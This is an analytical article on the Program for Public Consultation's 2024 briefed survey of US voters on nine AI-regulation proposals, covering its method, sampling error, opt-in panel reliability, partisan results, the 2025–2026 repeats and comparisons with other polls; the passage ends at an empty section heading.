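# The Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey on regulating artificial intelligence

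## How the survey was carried out

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) is a survey research group at the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy. Between February 16 and 23, 2024, it asked 3,610 registered US voters about nine proposals for regulating artificial intelligence, after briefing them on the subject and showing them arguments on both sides. PPC's director, Steven Kull, was the primary investigator. The results appeared that March in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus.

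The proposals on decision-making AI (programs whose decisions significantly affect people, for example on loans or medical coverage) would require tests of new programs, let the government audit those already in use, and make companies disclose how they trained their programs. The proposals on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio made to look or sound real, would require labels on them, ban them in campaign advertisements, and ban the sharing of pornographic deepfakes without the consent of the person shown. The other proposals would create a federal agency for AI and have the US seek both an international agency to regulate large-scale AI and a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision.

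PPC briefs respondents before asking for their opinions, which standard polls don't do. Voice of the People, a nonpartisan organization that sponsors PPC's national surveys and takes the findings to Congress, says that on many issues Americans lack information or have wrong information, and haven't heard the main arguments. Their answers therefore shift with small changes in a question's wording, which makes them a poor guide for policymakers. PPC accepts in *What is Public Consultation?* that a standard poll can work well when people have already thought an issue through. Few people had thought through rules for testing loan software in early 2024. Three-quarters of the respondents said they had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI, but people can have heard of ChatGPT without having a view on who should certify a hiring program.

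PPC also argues in the same essay that consulting a briefed public is likely to promote consensus. On its *About Us* page, it advertises more than 250 policy positions that, by Voice of the People's count, majorities of both parties support. PPC would presumably like to find agreement, which is a reason to read the briefings closely, though it doesn't show that this survey is slanted. PPC makes the briefings easy to check by publishing the full questionnaire.

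### The pre-testing module

PPC calls its format a policymaking simulation because respondents go through roughly the same steps as a legislator: a briefing, then arguments for and against, then a decision. The longest run of arguments concerned pre-testing, which would require a program to pass a test before general use. PPC's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, the questionnaire with the results filled in, shows this part question by question.

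Respondents first read a general briefing. PPC explained that AI programs now learn from examples and make decisions that used to need human intelligence, and that healthcare, banking, education and criminal justice already use them. It then described benefits such as possible new drugs, earlier detection of tumors, fewer traffic deaths and several trillion dollars of economic growth. Next, it raised concerns. Some programs had broken regulations without being told to, given wrong information, or treated people unfairly by race or gender. People had also used AI to spread misinformation, make convincing fake videos and steal private data. PPC added that some AI experts fear highly autonomous systems could escape human control, while others think this fear is exaggerated.

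Next PPC introduced what it called the "preventative approach". Respondents read that a government can wait until a product has harmed consumers or step in beforehand, as it does when it makes new drugs pass a series of tests before sale. PPC repeated the comparison with drugs when it introduced pre-testing. The comparison looks like the most questionable choice in the module, since whether AI resembles a drug is one of the points in dispute. The first opposing argument included a flat denial that it does. By then respondents had read the comparison three times, twice in text that PPC presented as neutral background.

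The proposal covered new programs that make significant decisions in healthcare, banking, housing, education, employment, legal services and utilities. PPC's examples included a bank's program for choosing who gets a loan, a government program for deciding who is eligible for food stamps, and a utility's program for allocating electricity in a shortage. The government, or an independent third party it had verified, would check whether a program follows regulations and professional best practice, protects private data and resists hacking, and whether it has unintended biases against particular groups. A program that failed could not go into general use.

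Respondents then read ten arguments, five for and five against in alternating order, and rated each from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing". One supporting argument was about a program that state governments used to detect unemployment insurance fraud. Its errors led to false accusations against thousands of people, who had wages taken to repay their benefits, and some ended up evicted. Another was that companies racing to market cut corners on safety testing, that caution is worth some lost innovation, and that more caution about the internet and social media might have prevented some of the country's present problems.

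Respondents also read arguments against pre-testing: that private companies can respond to new risks faster than government can, that the industry was already developing standards and had volunteered to test its products, and that officials might be no better at testing. Another argument was that pre-testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power, because they could write their own liberal or conservative bias into the tests, which would make the programs worse at their actual jobs.

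The table lists all ten arguments in the order in which respondents met them, with the percentage who found each very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument | Side | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | For | 86 | 86 | 89 |
| Government should act only on clear evidence of a problem | Against | 51 | 53 | 49 |
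| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| The private sector moves faster and already tests | Against | 59 | 66 | 53 |
| A fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands | For | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | Against | 56 | 57 | 54 |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | For | 87 | 85 | 90 |
| Companies lose customers if they harm them | Against | 49 | 52 | 45 |
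| Many programs treat minorities, older people and women worse | For | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| Officials would insert their own bias into the tests | Against | 66 | 68 | 62 |

Between 81% and 87% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 49–66% for each opposing one. The warning about officials' bias was the most convincing opposing argument, and most Democrats found it convincing too. The gap between the two sides is wider among people with strong reactions. Between 39% and 54% called the supporting arguments "very convincing", compared with 15–26% for the opposing ones.

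Many respondents must have accepted points from both sides. If 81% were persuaded that AI programs are often biased and 66% that officials would be, then at least 47% found both arguments convincing. A high rating is therefore evidence that people thought an argument had some merit, but weaker evidence of which side they would choose.

Part of the gap may also come from the way PPC wrote the arguments. Three of the supporting arguments describe harm that had already happened to benefit claimants, patients and loan applicants, and the two that describe the victims most fully got the two highest ratings. None of the opposing arguments gives a comparable example, such as a useful medical program that a testing rule had held back. Opponents of pre-testing can't easily identify people who were harmed because a product never reached the market, but PPC could have used an example from another regulated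 industry.

After presenting the arguments, PPC restated the proposal and asked respondents to rate how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, where 0 means "not at all acceptable", 5 "just tolerable" and 10 "very acceptable". PPC then asked whether they favored or opposed it, and 80.5% chose "favor". Unlike the second question, the scale lets respondents indicate that they find a proposal tolerable without liking it.

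The survey presented no arguments about audits, though it presented two to four for most of the other proposals. Respondents read that the government or a third party would check programs already in use and that companies would have to fix any problems found. They then rated the proposal on the scale and made their final choice. Their answers on audits therefore rest on the arguments they had just read about pre-testing.

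Before the survey went out, experts on each side of the debate reviewed the entire text to ensure that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest ones in circulation. Kull and colleagues made changes in response. PPC also ran a standard readability test to check that a person with a high-school education could follow the material. The questionnaire's footnotes attribute the opposing case to actual opponents of such rules, including the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group whose complaint about "woke" AI is the basis for the argument on officials' bias. PPC's report does not name the reviewers or list the changes they requested. Such a review might not catch an effect like that of the repeated drug comparison, in which each sentence is accurate but the repetition may slant the survey.

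### The sample and the margin of error

For the AI survey, PPC used an opt-in panel, a pool of people who had signed up to take surveys. The supplier, Precision Sample, has access to more than 9 million such people in the United States through a network of online, mobile and social-media panels. It invited a random selection of these volunteers and used quotas to bring each demographic group close to its proper share of the sample. For earlier policymaking simulations (34 surveys over five years, with more than 90,000 respondents), PPC had used a panel that the firm Nielsen Scarborough recruited by phone and mail through random sampling.

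PPC then weighted the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily and people from overrepresented groups less. It used Census Bureau figures to weight by age, gender, education, income, race and region, and it also weighted by party affiliation.

Nine full modules would have made the questionnaire very long, so PPC randomly split the sample into thirds. All respondents answered questions about pre-testing, audits and the federal agency. Each of the other six proposals went to two of the thirds, or about 2,407 people, so every respondent considered seven proposals. Because the division was random, the thirds are comparable, and the split reduces precision somewhat but introduces no bias of its own.

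Kull and colleagues state a margin of error that varies from ±1.3 to ±1.8 percentage points. These numbers come from the textbook formula for a simple random sample,

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 sets the level of confidence at 95%. For pre-testing, with 80.5% in favor among all 3,610 respondents, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.805 × 0.195/3,610), or 1.3 points. For the disclosure of training data, with 72.2% in favor among about 2,407, it gives 1.96 × √(0.722 × 0.278/2,407), or 1.8 points. (In its press release the Program for Public Consultation puts the lower end at 1.4, which is the formula's result for audits and for the federal agency.) The range applies to the national figures. For Republicans or Democrats alone n is smaller and the margin wider.

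The match shows that PPC made no allowance for weighting. Unequal weights reduce precision because the result depends more on the respondents with the largest weights. The report gives a median weight of 1.5 and a mean of 2.0, which suggests that a minority of respondents had quite heavy weights, but the loss of precision depends on how widely the weights spread, and neither number measures that. If weighting had left the survey with the precision of a sample half its size, the actual margin of error would range from about ±1.8 to ±2.5 points. This is a modest correction when the majorities are above 70%.

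The bigger problem is that the formula assumes random selection from the population. It measures only chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In an opt-in panel, people select themselves with unknown probabilities, and any connection between joining the panel and holding an opinion pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose 70% of voters truly favored a rule, and supporters were 30% more likely to be in the panel than opponents of the same age, education and party. The survey would then report about 75% support, whether it had 3,000 respondents or 300,000. The stated margin does not include this kind of error, so it is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

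### How far to trust an opt-in panel

Researchers can measure the size of such errors by asking survey questions whose true answers are known from government records or very large federal surveys. The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, published in 2023, did this with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health and work. Three panels recruited by random sampling missed the benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Three opt-in samples missed by an average of 5.8 points, and the most accurate of them missed by 5.0. An academic comparison, *The Accuracy of Measurements*, also found opt-in panels the least accurate, though it cites studies of pre-election polls in which opt-in samples were at least as accurate as random ones.

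An average error of 5.8 points matters less for a proposal that 80% favor than it would in a close election. The errors Pew found also varied widely by question. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and the share receiving Social Security by 15, yet all six samples came close on how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election. That is mildly encouraging for a survey about politics. But there is no official count of opinions on AI regulation to check against, and people who answer online surveys for rewards could well feel differently about software than other people do.

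Some of the error comes from "bogus respondents", who click through for the payment or misstate who they are. In a well-known case from December 2023, The Economist published a poll by YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel. According to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the poll found a striking amount of Holocaust denial among adults under 30, and the result spread widely. Pew Research Center then surveyed a randomly recruited panel and found very little. Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, concluded that the earlier poll may have unintentionally misled the public. Pew's benchmark study had already found large errors in opt-in polls for young and Hispanic adults.

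*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of screening out bogus respondents in a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 adults: trap questions for inattentive people, a commercial prescreening system, and matching respondents to a national voter file. Removing bogus cases generally improved the data, but no single method reliably solved the problem, and voter-file matching increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

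One of the faults Mercer measured was "yea-saying", or agreeing regardless of the question. PPC's survey is vulnerable to this, since it repeatedly asked whether an argument was convincing and then whether respondents favored a proposal. If a tenth of the sample had been bogus respondents who all answered "favor", removing them would lower support for pre-testing from 80.5% to about 78%. Support would fall to an even split only if 61% of the sample had been bogus in this way. Yea-saying also cannot easily explain why the supporting arguments did so much better than the opposing ones, because a person who agrees with everything raises the ratings of both. If anything, it may have raised the opposing arguments' ratings more, since those were much closer to half.

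A newer worry is that AI programs fill in surveys. Dimock (2026), Pew's president, warned in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that fake respondents, including AI-enabled bot farms, have become more sophisticated and harder to remove, though he granted that some opt-in pollsters have decent records. The scale of the AI problem is in dispute. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that showing an AI agent can complete a survey when given the link is a much weaker finding than showing that agents go undetected in a managed panel, which in their view nobody has done. A leading journal rejected their reply, and one of them works for a company that runs such a panel, but the distinction seems right to methodologists on either side. The dispute matters more for surveys taken now than for one from February 2024.

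Random sampling also has problems. Few of the people pollsters contact agree to take part, and OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, notes that low response rates can reintroduce the selection bias that random sampling is meant to avoid. Pew's three randomly recruited panels all overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer indicates much about a survey's accuracy.

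The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) answers the critics with a study, described on its *Methodology* page, that compared its opt-in sample with samples that other researchers, including some at Stanford University and Pew, had analyzed. According to the page, PPC's sample did better than all the other opt-in samples and nearly as well as the random ones. This would be a strong reply if the details support it, but the page's summary gives only the ranking, without error figures or a list of benchmarks, and PPC is evaluating its own sample.

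According to the same page, a firm called QuantifyAI now manages the samples and screens out bots and duplicate respondents. PPC adds attention checks, questions that expose false claims (such as having won an Olympic gold medal in the past week), and a speed limit that removes anyone going through the survey at about three times the average reading speed. The speed limit matters most for a policymaking simulation, because a respondent who skips the briefing is in effect taking a standard poll. For the 2024 survey, Kull and colleagues mention only Precision Sample's "20-step validation process" and do not report how many respondents PPC removed.

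## What respondents supported

Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents favored all nine proposals in 2024. The lowest support in any group was 64%, among independents for the disclosure of training data. PPC asked about six of the proposals again in 2025 and seven in 2026, and national support was at least 74% each time.

The table gives the percentage in favor. In 2026 PPC used much shorter questions and presented no arguments, so the last column is only loosely comparable with the others.

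| Proposal | 2024, all | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | 2025, all | 2026, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing of new decision-making AI | 81 | 76 | 88 | 71 | 79 | 78 |
| Audits of decision-making AI in use | 77 | 74 | 82 | 73 | 78 | 74 |
| Disclosure of training data | 72 | 67 | 81 | 64 | 74 | not asked |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83 | 83 | 85 | 76 | 80 | 86 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 84 | 83 | 86 | 80 | 80 | 82 |
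| Ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | 86 | 85 | 87 | 83 | not asked | not asked |
| Federal AI agency | 74 | 68 | 81 | 68 | not asked | 80 |
| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 81 | 77 | 85 | 78 | 74 | 79 |
| International agency for large-scale AI | 77 | 71 | 84 | 71 | not asked | 77 |

### What the proposals would do

Pre-testing and audits would apply only to decision-making AI, and both would check for legal compliance, security and bias. A company whose program failed an audit would have to correct and redistribute it.

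Neither check would show whether a powerful general model could help someone attack a power grid, or whether its operators could shut it down. Such a model would have to pass the test only if someone planned to use it for decisions like hiring or lending, so the 81% who favored pre-testing were not endorsing a licensing system for the most powerful models.

The disclosure rule was much narrower than the arguments for and against it suggested. A company would have to give the government, on request, a summary of its training data and a description of how it obtained them, leaving out sensitive information about individuals. The Program for Public Consultation gave respondents a supporting argument about looking "inside the AI program", including how it was programmed, and an opposing argument that compared the rule to a search of the company's property.

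The labeling rule would apply to any deepfake distributed publicly. A video would have to show the label the whole time the deepfake is on screen, and an audio deepfake would have to open with a spoken statement. Entertainment would be exempt if the person portrayed had consented. The ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements would cover both campaigns and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections), and would apply even to labeled deepfakes. The ban on sharing sexual deepfakes would not apply to people who make them for private use.

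The federal agency would monitor AI programs, define best practices, recommend regulations to Congress and the executive branch, and enforce regulations already adopted. The weapons treaty would allow AI to find and lock onto targets, but a person would have to make the decision to fire. A UN agency would inspect members' weapons systems, and countries that did not join the treaty would face pressure to also ban weapons that can fire without a human decision.

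Only the proposal for an international agency targeted the most powerful general models, though the federal agency could presumably monitor them too. Member countries would agree on rules to ensure that operators can always shut down large-scale AI programs, and that the programs resist hacking and misuse and don't cause major unintended harm. The countries would also disclose information about their programs and accept inspections. Before answering, respondents read a reminder that experts disagree about the danger of losing control of AI. They also read that more than half of the AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

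### Differences between groups

Democrats and Republicans differed by only about 2 points on each of the deepfake proposals. Democrats were 12 to 14 points more supportive of pre-testing, disclosure, the federal agency and the international agency. The gap on audits was only 7 points, although audits, like those four proposals, give officials power over companies. Republicans tend to distrust such power, but that may not fully explain the larger gaps.

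Independents supported the proposals on decision-making AI and deepfakes less than members of either party did, and supported the federal agency and the two international proposals about as much as Republicans did. Many independents seem to have been more lukewarm than hostile. On the acceptability scale, 26% of them rated pre-testing exactly 5 ("just tolerable"), compared with 16% of the whole sample, while the share who rated it below 5 was only 3 points higher than in the whole sample.

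PPC also sorted respondents into six groups, from very red to very blue, by the partisan lean of their congressional district (Cook PVI). Support was at least 68% in every group on every proposal. For pre-testing it was 79% in very red districts and 84% in very blue ones, a smaller gap than the one between the parties, as expected, because every district contains voters of both. These results matter to members of Congress, who are elected by district, but they add little independent evidence, because if most Republicans, most Democrats and most independents favor a rule, almost any mixture of them will too. Kull and colleagues could match only 72% of respondents to a district, which leaves an average of about 430 per group, or 290 for the proposals that went to two-thirds of the sample. Differences of 4 or 5 points between neighboring groups could easily be due to chance.

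Respondents differed more by education than by party. Support for pre-testing was 69% among people with no more than a high-school education and 85% among those with an advanced degree, according to Kull and colleagues' slides on the 2024 survey. Support also rose with income, from 75% below $30,000 to 86% above $150,000, but barely varied by age or gender. It was slightly lower among Black (77%) and Hispanic (79%) respondents than among white respondents (82%). The groups described as most at risk in the supporting arguments, such as benefit claimants and racial minorities, were therefore if anything slightly less supportive of pre-testing.

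The education figures seem inconsistent with the weighting. Support for deepfake labels was 72% among people with no more than a high-school education and at most 85% in each of the other groups. If the first group had made up 30% of the sample, roughly its share of registered voters, national support could not have been much above 81%, but PPC reported 83%. The weighted sample probably had too few people from this group, unless the slides are wrong; they do mislabel two of the arguments about weapons. Weighting the group to its full share would lower support for most of the proposals by 2 or 3 points.

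### How strong the support was

The acceptability scale shows that some of the support was weak. While 81% favored pre-testing, only 71% rated it above 5. If everyone in that 71% favored it, so did about two-thirds of those who found it just tolerable. The gap between the two shares was largest for the weapons treaty, which 81% favored and 68% rated above 5. Disclosure had the lowest share of ratings above 5, at 63% overall, 59% among Republicans and 53% among independents. A majority of each group still rated every proposal above 5, though some of the majorities among independents were thin.

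Many people also favored a proposal after finding an argument against it convincing. On disclosure, 83% were convinced by the argument that, without the rule, the government could learn of illegally collected data only from a whistleblower. But 68% were convinced by the constitutional objection that officials who suspect wrongdoing should have to persuade a judge before a company hands anything over, so at least half the respondents found both arguments convincing. Only 27% opposed the rule, so at least 39% of respondents accepted the constitutional objection and still favored disclosure.

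The proposal for an international agency had a similar result, with only one argument on each side. The argument that AI problems cross borders convinced 85%, and 58% were convinced that an agency with power to inspect private businesses would violate national sovereignty and abuse its authority. Since 23% opposed the proposal, at least a third of respondents shared the worry about sovereignty and still wanted the US to pursue the treaty. Opponents might find these people the easiest to win over in a real campaign, where they would repeat their best argument for months and supporters would have to defend a specific bill.

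Opinion on deepfakes looks firmer. Between 85% and 91% found each supporting argument convincing, and the only opposing argument that a majority found convincing was the free-speech case against labels (53%). The most convincing objection to the federal agency (61%) was that corporations could more easily lobby one agency than several. This objection concerns the design of regulation, so people who want stricter rules could easily agree with it, and 60% of Democrats found it convincing.

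### The 2025 repeat

Between July 30 and August 7, 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) put six of the 2024 proposals to 1,202 adults, leaving out those on sexual deepfakes, the federal agency and the international agency. The briefing and arguments in PPC's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are the same as those of 2024 apart from small updates, such as naming Gemini, Grok and Claude alongside ChatGPT. PPC gave a margin of error of ±3.0 points, which, unlike the 2024 figure, allows for weighting.

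National support for pre-testing, audits and disclosure changed by less than 2 points. Support for the deepfake proposals fell by 3 or 4 points, and support for the weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74%, which is more than chance would explain. The Program for Public Consultation's press release *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described support for pre-testing as barely changed.

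Republican support for pre-testing rose from 76% to 84%, for audits from 74% to 82%, and for disclosure from 67% to 77%. Democratic support fell on all six proposals, by 4 to 8 points, and independents' support fell by as much as 15 points. Republicans now supported pre-testing slightly more than Democrats did, at 84% against 81%. That 3-point lead could be chance in a sample of this size, but the loss of Democrats' earlier 12-point lead is much less likely to be.

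One possible explanation is the change of president. In 2025 a Republican administration would have run the tests, which might have reassured Republicans and worried Democrats. Consistent with this, Republican support rose on the three proposals that give the government power over AI companies and stayed about level on deepfakes and weapons.

Opposing arguments convinced a larger share of respondents than in 2024. The share convinced that precaution would hurt innovation rose from 51% to 60%, and the share convinced that companies have their own reasons not to harm customers rose from 49% to 59%. The largest increase was for the argument against deepfake labels that existing laws are enough, which rose from 40% to 53%, though support for labels fell by only 3 points. On pre-testing, supporting arguments still convinced a far larger share (77–84%) than opposing arguments did (59–69%). In the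 press release, Kull interpreted the results as showing that the public is wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

The Republican answers make it doubtful that these shifts reflect people changing their minds. The share of Republicans convinced by the innovation argument against pre-testing rose from 53% to 65%, while their ratings of the supporting arguments hardly moved. That should have lowered their support for pre-testing, but it rose by 8 points. It seems more likely that PPC reached a different set of Republicans, perhaps one more inclined to agree with whatever it read.

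The 2024 sample consisted of registered voters from Precision Sample, while the 2025 sample represented all adults and came from several other opt-in panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege. PPC also offered the 2025 survey in Spanish and added home ownership and marital status to the weighting. Including unregistered adults probably matters most for independents. The share of independents who had read or heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI rose from 8% in 2024 to 21% in 2025, even though the technology had become far more prominent. Some of the fall in their support may just reflect the inclusion of people who follow public affairs less closely.

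The geographic results are not comparable either. In 2025 PPC applied the Cook PVI to states instead of congressional districts, and "very red" meant the quarter of respondents living in the most Republican states, so a voter in a liberal city could count as living in a very red place. Support for pre-testing was 74% in very red states and 85% in very blue ones. That gap is about twice the one between very red and very blue districts in 2024, but because the method changed, it isn't evidence that the country had become more divided. Republicans were at least as supportive as Democrats, so party doesn't explain the gap. Support ranged from 75% among people with at most a high-school education to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees, so differences in education might explain it.

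### The 2026 surveys

In February 2026 Kull and colleagues asked 2,509 adults about seven of the proposals, leaving out those on disclosure and sexual deepfakes. About four-fifths of the sample saw each proposal. Respondents read a sentence or two about the proposal and chose "favor" or "oppose", without the briefing or any arguments, so the AI questions were in effect a standard poll.

Democrats were again more supportive than Republicans of both pre-testing (82% to 78%) and audits (77% to 73%). The same administration was still in office, which is evidence against the idea that the party in power explains the 2025 reversal. Support for the weapons treaty recovered to 79%, so the 2025 drop does not look like the start of a trend.

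The 2026 results also bear on whether the briefing slanted the 2024 survey. In 2026, 78% still favored pre-testing without having read a comparison with drug testing or about anyone whom a faulty program had accused of fraud. The full simulation may even have reduced support for some proposals. Support for the federal agency rose from 74% in 2024 to 80% in 2026, and from 68% to 79% among Republicans, who in 2026 had not read the claim that it would be a massive bureaucracy. But the surveys were two years apart and used different panels and populations. To isolate the effect of the briefing, PPC would have to give it to a random half of a single sample.

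Between May 27 and June 25, 2026, PPC then asked 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts the same short questions. PPC's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties supported all seven proposals in every state and district. Overall support ranged from 71% to 85% for pre-testing and from 58% to 77% for audits. Some district samples had only about 400 people, so the extremes partly reflect chance, and the true range is probably narrower.

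The AI questions opened a Program for Public Consultation (PPC) series on 14 topics. In October, PPC summed up the series by announcing 106 policies that majorities of both parties favor nationally. PPC chose the questions because the policies had already won bipartisan support in its earlier surveys, according to its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The total is therefore weak evidence of how often Republicans and Democrats agree on policy in general, but the result for each AI proposal is still a new measurement of its support.

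## How the results compare with other polls

The 2024 survey can't show how much the briefing changed people's answers, because PPC didn't ask for their opinions beforehand or put the same questions to a separate group without a briefing. PPC's short questions from 2026 and polls by other organizations indirectly suggest that the briefing did little to create the majorities, though PPC is the only source for several proposals.

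### What the briefing may have changed

The fairest comparison is between PPC's surveys of August 2025 and February 2026. Both covered all adults and drew on the same panel suppliers, but only the 2025 respondents read a briefing and arguments. In 2026, support was 1 point lower for pre-testing and 4 points lower for audits. It was 2 points higher for the ban on deepfakes in campaign ads, 5 points higher for the weapons treaty and 6 points higher for deepfake labels. Differences of up to about 4 points could easily be chance. There is therefore no sign that the briefing inflated support, and it may have lowered support for the treaty and the labels.

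The short questions were not neutral, however. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), the questionnaire for the state and district surveys, introduced testing and audits as ways to ensure that AI programs follow regulations, protect data and have no unintended biases, and it mentioned no drawbacks. The short question on the weapons treaty also left out the UN inspections, which may be why more people favored the treaty.

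The comparison with drug approval is easier to check because another pollster has used it. On June 10–11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute used web panels to poll 1,007 likely voters about the most advanced AI models. The table shows the results, in percentages, for five questions on testing or review from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The last column leaves out people who were unsure, since PPC offered only "favor" and "oppose".

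| Proposal | For | Against | Unsure | For, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks before release | 59 | 23 | 18 | 72 |
| Required government review, as opposed to voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 14 | 75 |
| Formal review, as for other products that affect public safety | 65 | 19 | 15 | 77 |
| Formal review, similar to the review of new drugs | 68 | 20 | 12 | 77 |
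| A bill making companies run safety tests before release | 71 | 13 | 16 | 85 |

Mentioning drugs seems to have added a few points at most. The same people answered all five questions, so the wording of one question could have affected answers to the next. PPC's respondents also saw the comparison to drugs three times instead of once. Even so, the comparison probably doesn't account for much of PPC's 81%.

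The lack of a "not sure" option in PPC's survey probably explains more of the gap between PPC and standard polls than the briefing does. Excluding unsure respondents, support in the institute's poll ranges from 72% to 85% (last column), which includes PPC's results for pre-testing in all three years. This comparison assumes that unsure people would split like everyone else if they had to choose, which may be wrong.

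The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), however, it presents the results as a public demand for binding standards, so they deserve the same caution as any interested party's polling. In the institute's favor, most of its questions about testing included an opposing argument.

PPC's briefing and arguments also described concrete harms, which may have made respondents more worried, but voters were uneasy about many of these uses of AI even without that material. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, which Kull and colleagues list beside their own results, majorities said they would not be comfortable with AI screening job applications (64%), loan applications (67%) or health insurance claims (71%). At least 61% of Republicans gave this answer in each case.

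Favor/oppose questions are also open to yea-saying. The institute's forced-choice questions are a partial check, because a respondent choosing between required and voluntary review has no "yes" to agree with. Respondents still preferred required review, by 65% to 22%. Agreement was higher, at 82–86%, on three statements with no opposing argument, such as that powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That may reflect yea-saying, or those proposals may simply be more popular.

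### Costs and alternatives

PPC did not state specific drawbacks as part of any proposal. For example, respondents did not read how long testing might delay a useful medical program or what the federal agency would cost taxpayers. They did read arguments that regulation would hurt innovation, but they could dismiss these as one side's claims. A question that includes a drawback in the choice tests support more strictly.

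Polls that ask people to choose between AI safety rules and faster development find majorities for the rules, but the size of the majority varies a lot. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall's report on a Gallup survey, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in AI and had no obvious interest in that result. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reported a smaller majority, with 62% wanting strict rules even if they slowed innovation and 20% wanting fewer rules even if that increased the risks.

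Opponents of regulation often warn that the US will fall behind China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict regulation by 33%, while 23% were unsure. More Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) saw limited regulation as the bigger risk. The 43% is a plurality for regulation, but it is far below the 81% in the Program for Public Consultation's survey.

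Other pollsters mentioned China and still found majorities for regulation or caution. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reported that a majority of 2,702 registered voters supported stricter regulation in April 2026. Balara (2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favored a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Being "careful" is easier to support than being "strict", so these questions differ in the rule they offer as well as in the drawback they mention. To measure the effect of the drawback alone, a pollster would have to give two random halves of one sample the same proposal and mention the drawback to only one half. Even then, a phrase like "more slowly" is vague, since a voter could accept a delay of a month but reject one of five years.

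Support also depends on what the alternative is. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures. Similarly, 57% preferred banning new data centers in their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred the ban to allowing them with safeguards. The same people answered both versions within minutes, so few of them could have changed their minds about AI in between.

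PPC's respondents could only accept or reject each proposal. Some who accepted pre-testing might have preferred a milder rule, such as stronger liability for companies whose programs cause harm. PPC's results show that voters prefer each rule to going without it, but not that they would choose it over other options.

### Briefed opinion and public opinion

PPC's main argument for briefing people is that their unbriefed answers are unstable. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania provides some evidence for this on AI. The center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the US and 0.55 on new data centers nearby, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. National opinion on data centers shifted sharply in those months, which explains part of the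 inconsistency, but many people probably had no settled view. The national share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed, though individuals could have changed their answers in opposite directions that canceled out.

The case against relying on briefed respondents is that voters outside the survey haven't read PPC's briefing. A senator who votes for pre-testing will answer to those voters, who may have seen months of advertisements against the bill. Whoever writes a briefing also decides which facts matter, even if everything in it is accurate.

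Newport, Shapiro and colleagues (2013) write in *Polling and Democracy*, a report for the main US association of pollsters, that leaders can follow public opinion when they think it reflects capable judgment, or explain to the public why they disagree. Briefed surveys seem more useful for deciding whether to follow public opinion. A leader who wants to explain a disagreement needs to know what people think now, including what they have got wrong.

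A deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. As the Program for Public Consultation and its partners describe it, a representative sample first answers standard questions and then reads briefings that a bipartisan committee has reviewed. Participants meet for several days to hear experts and competing arguments and discuss the issues. They then answer the same questions again, and the difference shows how far their opinions moved.

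In deliberative polls for Texas electric utilities between 1996 and 1998, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy and energy efficiency rose substantially after deliberation. Unlike PPC's respondents, those participants were considering a price.

PPC's format is much cheaper than deliberative polling and can reach thousands of people, but its respondents read alone and can't question an expert or hear another participant's objections. PPC could also ask for opinions before the briefing, as deliberative polls do, at little cost. But people who have already answered may stick to their answer to seem consistent, so a separate group that gets no briefing would be better.

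### Support for regulation in general

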